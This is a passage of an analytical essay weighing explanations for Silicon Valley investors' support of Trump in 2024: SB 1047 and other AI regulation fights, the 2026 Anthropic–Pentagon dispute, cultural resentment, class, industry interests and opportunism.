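Andreessen could answer that the officials were talking about a second Biden term, which never came, so his claim cannot be refuted from the record of the first. Still, most likely at least one official spoke loosely or arrogantly about what the government could do, the two investors were sincerely alarmed, and Andreessen's account of the threat became more definite as he repeated it. His firm had invested in the AI start-ups xAI, Mistral and Character.AI, so it had reason to worry even without hearing of a finished plan.

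### Did SB 1047 push investors toward Trump?

California's SB 1047 is a weaker explanation. Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, wrote the bill, which would have made developers of the largest models take precautions against catastrophic harm and let the state's attorney general sue them. According to KQED's *California's Most Contested AI Bill Is Up for a Vote*, it applied only to models that cost more than $100 million to train. Critics such as Andrew Ng, an AI researcher who runs an investment fund, replied that start-ups would suffer anyway, because big companies would stop sharing their open models if they feared lawsuits over them, and smaller companies would have nothing to build on.

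| Date in 2024 | SB 1047 | Support for Trump |
|---|---|---|
| February 7 | Wiener introduces the bill | |
| May 21 | The state Senate passes it, 32 to 1 | |
| June | | Sacks and Palihapitiya host a fundraiser; Leone endorses Trump |
| July 13 | | Musk endorses Trump |
| July 16 | | Andreessen and Horowitz endorse Trump |
| August 16 | Nancy Pelosi comes out against the bill | |
| August 26 | Musk comes out for it | |
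| August 28–29 | The legislature passes the final version | |
| September 29 | Governor Newsom vetoes it | |

SB 1047 had already passed one house when these donors committed to Trump, so it could have influenced them. But the fight over it was loudest in August, after the endorsements. The July podcast gives no sign that the bill was a major grievance. None of its chapter titles mentions SB 1047, and the AI argument that Hetzner reports is about the federal order. The bill may have come up briefly in a chapter called "AI regulation".

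The dispute over SB 1047 did not follow party lines either. Musk, Trump's largest donor, supported the bill. Fortune (2024) noted the awkwardness in December, when Musk was working closely with Trump and Trump was planning to scale back the Biden order. The bill's opponents included former House Speaker Pelosi, Ro Khanna and several other California Democrats in Congress, and Ron Conway, a San Francisco investor and longtime Democratic donor. An investor who wanted to stop the bill had powerful Democratic allies and needed a veto from a Democratic governor, which Trump could not help secure.

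The claim still has some merit. In June the start-up program Y Combinator gathered founders' signatures against the bill, and Andreessen Horowitz lobbied against it. Many people who had never paid attention to the state legislature watched its Democratic majority pass a bill they thought would cripple their companies, and Newsom's veto did not change how those legislators had voted. The fight also gave investors practice in organizing against AI rules. It could have hardened the views of people already leaning toward Trump, or won over less famous investors in the autumn, but it can't explain much about the best-known endorsements.

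### State laws and the AI super PACs

The same investors made AI a much bigger political cause after the election. Trump revoked Biden's AI order on his first day back, and the industry turned its attention to the states. In 2025 House Republicans put a ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws into a budget bill, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it. That December Trump signed an executive order against state AI laws. *Trump Signs EO Targeting State AI Laws*, a podcast episode from the Washington think tank CSIS, discussed the legal and political challenges the order was likely to face. An executive order cannot repeal a state law, and states were still regulating AI in late 2026. California's SB 53, a milder successor to SB 1047, had been in force since January, and similar laws in New York and Illinois were due to take effect at the start of 2027.

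Andreessen Horowitz and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, were among the main funders of Leading the Future, a super PAC that started in August 2025 with more than $100 million in commitments. Like Fairshake, it backed candidates in both parties. Anthropic, an AI company that favors more safety regulation, gave $20 million to a rival group in February 2026. Both groups spent on the 2026 midterms.

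This spending is poor evidence of what moved donors in 2024. AI companies were worth far more by 2026, so their investors had more to protect. The crypto fight was also largely won, which left donors free to turn to other issues. Having an ally in the White House made a national rule against state AI laws look possible, so the alliance with Trump may have led to the campaign for preemption rather than resulted from it. Conway, who had not followed the others to Trump, was an early backer of Leading the Future, which shows that donors could want light regulation of AI without supporting Trump, in 2026 as in 2024.

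### The Anthropic dispute of 2026

Critics found a better test of how much AI regulation mattered when the Trump administration began to restrict AI. Its conflict with Anthropic had been growing since October 2025, when Sacks accused the company of a "regulatory capture strategy based on fearmongering", meaning that it used talk of danger to get rules that would hurt competitors. Fortune (2025) reported that Reid Hoffman, whose venture firm had invested in Anthropic, defended the company as "one of the good guys".

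In February 2026 Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use its models without guarantees against mass surveillance and autonomous weapons. The administration labeled the company a "supply chain risk", and Trump told every federal agency to stop using its technology. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI signed its own Pentagon deal hours later, which OpenAI said contained the same restrictions in another form.

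The next restrictions went further and limited who could use a model at all. According to Platformer, the White House opposed a plan to expand access to Anthropic's Mythos from about 50 companies to 120 because the model was so good at finding ways to break into computer systems. In June Trump set up a voluntary scheme for developers to submit models for government testing up to 30 days before release. Techdirt reported that the government then made Anthropic turn off two newer models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and had OpenAI limit the release of GPT-5.6.

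Dean Ball, who had helped write Trump's first AI policy, said the scheme was in effect a licensing system with requirements nobody knew. The companies had little doubt about what the government expected. In July, Altman said OpenAI had made "many changes" during talks with the administration (Smillie, *Altman says OpenAI made ‘many changes’ during talks with U.S*, 2026). In September, he described the review of a later model, Astra, as voluntary and added, "But we of course did it" (Axios, *Altman raises stakes on government scrutiny as AI advances*, 2026).

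Techdirt, which is fiercely hostile to both Trump and the investors, argued that this was a worse version of what Andreessen and Horowitz had said they feared from Biden. It found no public sign that either man regretted his choice, and concluded that they had wanted access all along rather than free AI development. It cited Jason Calacanis, who hosts *All-In* with Sacks and Palihapitiya. Asked why investors had been so angry at Biden, Calacanis answered, "Because Biden didn't return their calls." He added that he was explaining other people's views, not his own.

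The silence counts against the grander claims on the podcast. People who said the country's future depended on keeping government away from AI models might have been expected to object when the government had one switched off. But an investor whose companies need the administration's goodwill may prefer to complain in private, or may still think a Democrat would be worse.

The restrictions also did not cover open models, the part of the industry that start-up investors cared about most. Techdirt itself noted reports that the testing scheme would exclude them, though some critics thought its secrecy would favor large companies. On the July 2024 podcast, Horowitz objected only to regulating in advance, saying that "when things start happening that do need regulation, then we should regulate them". A model that can break into computer systems might well meet his condition. Ball similarly attributed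 the change of policy to AI becoming capable enough for the old warnings to start coming true.

The investors' side has mostly responded by attacking Anthropic. On March 1, 2026, after an old clip of Andreessen's interview with Weiss spread on X, Sacks wrote that Andreessen's account was "True" and that Biden's AI staff had gone to work for Anthropic as soon as the administration ended. MRC Free Speech America (2026), a conservative advocacy group, said the post got nearly 60 million views. In April the Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* (2026) reported that Buchanan and an official who had hired him had ties to a nonprofit funded by a major investor in Anthropic. On this view, the investors were consistent, because Anthropic stood for the same alliance of regulators and favored companies that they had opposed under Biden.

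Those ties are a reason to look more closely at Biden's advisers, but they don't confirm what anyone told Andreessen in May 2024. The reply also doesn't fit the events of 2026 well. Anthropic's quarrel with the Pentagon was over the terms of a military contract, not rules for start-ups, and that summer's restrictions also applied to OpenAI.

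## Culture, status, class and opportunism as explanations

Calacanis's explanation, that Biden didn't return the investors' calls, is about status more than policy. Journalists had been making similar arguments since the week of the July 2024 endorsements, and other writers soon added theories about ideas, class and self-interest. These explanations are attractive because policies that affected every investor don't explain why only a few turned to Trump. But they are harder to test than a claim about a tax proposal.

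### Resentment in July 2024

The day after Andreessen and Horowitz endorsed Trump, Reed Albergotti of Semafor argued that the shift had less to do with weighing pros and cons than with "vibes". He thought Biden had, on paper, been good for the industry. Two 2022 laws, on computer chips and clean energy, had sent it a great deal of public money, and technology companies had helped shape the AI order. But in his view, Musk and Andreessen saw themselves as voices of reason about "wokeness", a mostly critical term for progressive activism on race and gender. When they spoke up online, crowds of strangers and much of the press attacked them, and they came to resent being misunderstood.

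Newcomer's *Crypto, Antitrust and 'American Dynamism' on the Ballot* gives this some support, calling the candidates' differences on technology policy "actually pretty narrow". If so, policy can't explain why investors quarreled so fiercely. Crypto is an exception, though, because Trump had promised to fire the SEC's chair.

Albergotti also believed the change went beyond famous names. He had heard from people in those circles that a surprising number of mid-level executives had drifted toward Trump over four years. These executives were rich from stock options, and until recently almost all of them had opposed him. Donations show little sign of this drift. The Los Angeles Times found very few of the Valley's past Democratic donors giving to Trump. The newspaper's count ends before the summer, but a four-year drift should have begun to show by then.

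Resentment alone also doesn't explain who backed Trump. Many progressives blamed Facebook for Trump's victory in 2016, so its head, Mark Zuckerberg, had at least as much criticism to resent as Andreessen did, yet he endorsed nobody in 2024.

The same month, Noahpinion's *Understanding the new Tech Right*, by the economist Noah Smith, listed seven causes. Three were the business grievances over taxes and regulation, antitrust, and crypto. The other four were the "techlash", when the press and progressives turned against the industry; diversity programs and employee activism; lingering bitterness over "cancel culture", when online crowds tried to shame people out of their jobs; and what Smith called ethnic issues.

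Smith's account of the techlash makes culture and business hard to separate. He thought people who are attacked repeatedly start to side with their attackers' opponents. But he also thought hostile coverage was an early sign of hostile policy, so an investor who took offense at a newspaper might simply have been predicting policy correctly.

The argument about diversity programs is weaker, as Smith partly conceded. He argued that companies with near-monopolies had profits to spare for social causes, and that they began cutting diversity programs when business got harder after 2022. But if executives could cut the programs themselves, they didn't need a Republican president to do it. Smith replied that Biden's strong support for the programs might eventually make cutting them costly.

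When he cited ethnic issues, he was referring to some Jewish donors, such as the investor Bill Ackman, who were alarmed by antisemitism in the campus protests over Gaza, and to many Asian Americans in the Bay Area who were frightened by violent attacks and angry at progressives who opposed more policing. If these concerns had moved large numbers of people in the industry, Santa Clara County, which has a very large Asian American population, should have swung further toward Trump than California did, but it didn't.

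Smith warned that news stories about the shift "exaggerate enormously". He suspected that a minority had always leaned right and was now more open about it, because supporting Trump no longer meant losing friends or business. Given so many causes, he thought it might be surprising that more people hadn't moved. The list of seven pressures has trouble explaining why only some did, since most of the pressures affected the whole industry and at least one will fit almost anyone who switched.

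### Andreessen's "Deal"

Tarnoff wrote about status in The New York Review of Books in September 2024, arguing that Democrats won over Silicon Valley's leaders in the 1990s with friendly policies and flattery, then stopped flattering them. The region had once been Republican, and Santa Clara County voted for the party's candidate in every presidential election from 1972 to 1984. In August 2021 Biden left Musk out of a White House meeting of electric car makers, reportedly because of Tesla's hostility to unions. Horowitz remembered Obama as "always interested in what business had to say". Tarnoff thought this wording showed that being ignored was what hurt.

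Andreessen gave an insider's version of this story in January 2025, in interviews with Ross Douthat of The New York Times and Peter Robinson of Stanford's Hoover Institution. In the 1990s, he said, everybody in the Valley took for granted an unspoken bargain that he calls "the Deal". A founder could build a company, create jobs, take it public, get rich, and then give the money away. In return, the press admired him, the White House invited him, and American officials stood up for his business abroad. His obituary would call him an entrepreneur and a philanthropist. By Andreessen's account, practically everyone he knew accepted these terms, and practically everyone under 50 was a Democrat.

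Andreessen dates the break to 2013. He said the Iraq War, the financial crisis and the Occupy Wall Street protests had radicalized a generation of students, who then took jobs at technology companies and began pressing their employers on politics. He sat on Facebook's board and had invested in Twitter, so he was present when some of these companies first tried to define hate speech and misinformation. He thinks those discussions led to political censorship. By 2018 or 2019 he was wondering what had gone wrong, and he called the four years after 2020 "completely insane".

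In Harvard Magazine's *Why Is Silicon Valley Turning Conservative?*, a former Obama official named Jones also recalls a friendship between Democrats and the Valley, one that "didn't feel like a marriage of convenience". After the financial crisis, Jones says, people saw Wall Street as cheating and technology founders as making real things.

Andreessen's record fits the second half badly. He backed Mitt Romney, a Republican, in 2012, when by his account the Deal was still working, and Hillary Clinton in 2016, three years after it had started to break down. The loss of the Deal may explain why he was willing to leave the Democrats, but not why he did so in 2024.

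Andreessen's account also calls for caution because he was describing events up to thirty years old, at a time when he was spending half his weeks at Mar-a-Lago advising Trump and his circle. The reason he put first also changed, from the tax in July to the AI meetings in November. These accounts can all be true, since a person may lose sympathy with a party slowly and then leave over a single proposal. But anyone who has publicly changed sides has an interest in saying that the side they left changed first.

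Leaked messages suggest that Andreessen did not invent his cultural complaints for interviewers. *Marc Andreessen and the Billionaire Victims Club* (Last, 2025) quotes texts he sent to allies in the Trump White House, which The Washington Post obtained. "The combination of DEI and immigration is politically lethal," he wrote, referring to diversity, equity and inclusion programs. He believed that the two together shut most children of Trump voters out of higher education. Still, he was writing to people likely to agree with him, after he had joined their side, and the messages can't show what moved him before the election.

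Andreessen also told Douthat that elite universities were turning students into "America-hating communists". In *Why Big Tech Turned Against Democrats — and Democracy*, Krugman answered with Brookings Institution research, which found that confidence in technology companies had collapsed across every age, race, education and party group it examined. Radical professors can't have caused all of such a broad decline. But the finding concerns the general public, and Andreessen may still be right about the young staff of a few San Francisco companies.

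Krugman himself thinks technology leaders see themselves as special and were outraged when Biden's officials treated their industry like any other. George Packer of The Atlantic made a similar argument in a 2026 interview with Fresh Air, saying that regulators and younger employees had both offended very powerful people who believed in their "right to rule" their industry. If wounded status was the cause, better treatment should have kept at least some of them with the Democrats. Kovacevich said in July 2024 that it probably would have. Nobody can test this now, but Horowitz's promise to donate to Harris, whom he knew personally, is consistent with it.

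### Ideas, classes and industries

Some writers altogether rejected the claim that left-wing critics had driven technology leaders away. The political scientist Henry Farrell replied to it in his newsletter soon after the election, when Smith and other commentators were making it. *Big Tech's Class War Politics*, an essay by the writer John Ganz in Unpopular Front, quotes Farrell's argument at length.

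Farrell thinks two sets of ideas collapsed at about the same time. One was the Democrats' neoliberalism, the faith in markets and light regulation that had guided the party since the 1990s. The other was what the political scientist Kevin Munger calls the "Palo Alto Consensus", roughly the belief that connecting people online would make the world freer. As long as both held, Democrats and founders could easily see themselves as allies. Farrell draws on the political economist Mark Blyth to explain what happened next. People know their interests and who shares them when times are stable, but in a crisis they become unsure, and whoever has a ready explanation of what went wrong can pull them into a new coalition.

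This explanation can account for why Hoffman and Andreessen, who both invested in crypto, ended up on opposite sides, which simpler theories struggle to explain. If interests are open to interpretation, people with similar holdings may understand theirs differently. But almost any pattern of endorsements would fit this explanation. It also doesn't explain the timing well, because both sets of ideas were already in trouble by 2017, when most founders in the Broockman survey had just supported Clinton.

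Farrell had also written an essay for American Affairs about the Silicon Valley right, finished before Andreessen and Horowitz endorsed Trump. In it, as he explained in Programmable Mutter's *What went wrong with the Silicon Valley right*, he argued that the Valley's thinkers had become "drunk" on their own business model and wanted to remake world politics along the lines of a start-up. Harrington (2024), summarizing her own article in The Atlantic, traces the billionaires' agenda to comic books and science fiction. Both are better explanations of what these men want than of why they acted in 2024, because the men had been reading science fiction and funding start-ups for decades.

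Ganz added a "back-of-the-napkin class analysis", in which a minority of the Valley's owners was trying to take back control from professional and managerial employees. Those employees had been growing restless. More white-collar workers were joining unions, many young graduates were interested in socialism, and arguments about race and gender were disrupting offices. Ganz's model for the owners' response is Musk's conduct at Twitter, where he laid off much of the staff and took personal control of what the platform carried. Ganz argues that Trump's immigration restrictions didn't put these owners off, even though technology companies need skilled foreign workers, because the owners hope to replace much of their workforce with AI.

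Schneider argues in *Tech's Turn to Trump was a Labor Story* that tech leaders backed Trump because "they want more power over their workers." He points to engineers' refusal during Trump's first term to build tools for the military and immigration authorities, and to the layoffs and return-to-office orders that followed Musk's purchase of Twitter. A comment under Smith's essay suggests a possible reason for the timing. When interest rates were low and engineers were scarce, bosses had to keep their staff happy. Once rates rose and hiring slowed, they could reveal their politics without fearing a revolt.

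But by 2024 the bosses had largely won without Trump, under a Democratic president. Musk had cut most of Twitter's staff, Meta had made mass layoffs, and Google had fired dozens of employees who occupied its offices to protest its contracts with Israel. Owners may have worried about Biden's appointees to the National Labor Relations Board, which oversees union elections. Tarnoff called the board the most pro-labor since the 1940s. But most founders already wanted weaker unions in 2017, soon after backing Clinton, so that wish can't by itself explain why some later changed parties.

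The list of endorsers also fits poorly with both the class theory and Andreessen's story about radical employees. Apart from Musk, most of the prominent endorsers were investors, whose firms have small staffs. The heads of Google and Meta, who had dealt with far more employee activism, endorsed nobody. Continued fear of their workers may have kept them quiet, but the layoffs of 2022 and 2023 should have reduced that fear, and Zuckerberg waited until Trump had won.

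Class also can't explain why people in the same job backed different candidates. David Cowan, an investor at the venture firm Bessemer, supported Harris even though he said in ABC News' *Which candidate is better for tech innovation?* that venture capitalists had "a lot of practical reasons" to support Trump, such as policies that might lift profits and share prices.

The political scientist Thomas Ferguson starts from industries instead of classes. His "investment theory" holds that parties compete mainly for the support of major donors, whose needs depend on their industries. When the economy changes, different industries pay for the parties, and the parties change with them. In Phenomenal World's *Political Investments* (2024), he noted that a strong minority in Silicon Valley believed the big platforms were draining start-ups, and that the Republican wing around Vance agreed. In *Tech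 Capital Is Dominating American Politics* (September 2025), he discussed the rise of "red tech" among Republicans and a conflict inside the Democratic Party between workers and investors in AI and crypto.

Ferguson's theory has an advantage in that researchers can test it against contribution records, but he is wary of quick results. In December 2024 he and his colleagues were still assembling their figures for that year's election. Donors appear in the federal records under several versions of their names, and the industry labels are unreliable. He once found the chairman of the country's largest health insurer listed as retired. He also warned that public statements are "imperfect evidence" without access to private archives, a warning that applies to nearly everything Andreessen has said on the subject.

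The theory has trouble explaining divided industries. Venture capitalists as a group still gave mostly to Democrats in 2024. A narrower version, in which only investors in crypto and military technology moved toward Trump, fits better but still doesn't explain Hoffman and Cuban. Venture investors put $7.17 billion into a record 356 aerospace and defense companies in 2023, according to figures Tarnoff cites, and Andreessen Horowitz had stakes in both crypto and military technology.

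### Opportunism before and after the election

Smith's essay also raised the possibility of opportunism. In mid-July 2024 Trump was the heavy favorite, and backing the next president is good business whatever one believes. The dates count against this as a general explanation. Sacks, Leone and Maguire had all committed to Trump before Biden's disastrous debate in late June. A pure opportunist would also have hedged after Harris entered the race and it tightened. Horowitz did so by promising her money, but Musk went on to spend far more on Trump, and Andreessen kept supporting him. According to The New Republic's *How the Tech World Turned Evil*, Andreessen spent $5.5 million to elect Trump and later helped Musk find staff for his cost-cutting office, the Department of Government Efficiency.

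These men differ from those who approached Trump after he had won. *How Did the Democrats Lose Silicon Valley?*, from Harvard's Ash Center, distinguishes leaders such as Altman and Zuckerberg, who moved away from the Democrats, from strong Trump supporters such as Musk, Thiel and Andreessen. A change in political beliefs is hardly needed to explain the first group's behavior. Trump had repeatedly attacked Meta, and as president he could seriously harm the company. González, in *The Rise of the Techno-Tyrants*, attributes the Valley's support to "opportunism, appeasement or fear". Appeasement and fear fit the latecomers much better than the people who raised money for Trump in June.

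Yet Trump had won in 2016 too, and the industry did not court him in the same way. That December Thiel arranged a meeting between Trump and the leaders of the biggest technology companies, but it had little effect, according to Jacob Silverman, whose book on the tech right is reviewed in LSE (2026). Something besides victory must have changed by 2024, possibly the stigma of being seen with Trump. Packer reports that Sacks said on his podcast, a week before his June fundraiser, that many people at his level privately supported Trump but were afraid to say so. Sacks wanted the fundraiser to make open support acceptable. If he was right, part of the apparent conversion was existing supporters going public.

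The rewards were large. Within six months of taking office Trump had pardoned convicted crypto executives and disbanded the Justice Department's crypto enforcement team. He then signed the GENIUS Act, which requires companies that issue stablecoins, tokens meant to hold a steady value, to back them fully with dollars or similar assets. Many Democrats also voted for it. But benefiting from a policy doesn't prove that someone changed sides to get it, and backing Trump early was not the only way to gain access to his administration. By 2026 the president's science and technology council, which Sacks co-chaired, included Andreessen and three people who had not endorsed Trump: Zuckerberg, Google's co-founder Sergey Brin and Nvidia's chief executive Jensen Huang.

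Sacks's record shows how hard it can be to tell belief from ambition. After the attack on the Capitol in January 2021, he called it an insurrection and said that Trump was finished in national politics. He then supported Ron DeSantis, Florida's governor, for the 2024 nomination before turning to Trump, and began to call himself a populist. These shifts look opportunistic, but his cultural views are decades older than his interest in Trump. In the 1990s he and Thiel wrote a book attacking multiculturalism at Stanford.

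IWM's *Tech Bros and Total Information Awareness* divides Trump's supporters in the industry into opportunists and ideologues, and McGillis (2026), in *How liberals lost tech*, thinks liberals underestimate the ideologues. McGillis accepts that Biden's policies may explain Andreessen and Horowitz's support, but thinks Thiel and others like him are sincerely hostile to established institutions and aren't just tolerating populism to get deregulation. In a January 2020 email, a year before Biden took office, Thiel wrote about a "broken generational compact" that had left younger Americans shut out. Some of Trump's populist allies are cool toward his supporters in tech. Steve Bannon, once Trump's chief strategist, told Packer that Sacks had promoted the industry's interests so clumsily that he was turning Trump's base against the industry.

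Opportunists should pull back when an alliance stops benefiting them, and reports from 2026 conflict on whether they have. McGillis quotes the technology writer Jasmine Sun, who saw "a sense of embarrassment and a sense of retreat" among investors like Andreessen and Horowitz. Two months later, Jacobin's *Silicon Valley Is Drifting Farther and Farther Right* (2026) described a well-funded right-wing intellectual scene that was still growing. Musk's public quarrel with Trump in 2025 is hard to explain as opportunism, because his rocket company depends on federal contracts. Andreessen Horowitz's conduct is easier to explain as business, since the AI super PAC it helped fund for the 2026 midterms worked with both parties.
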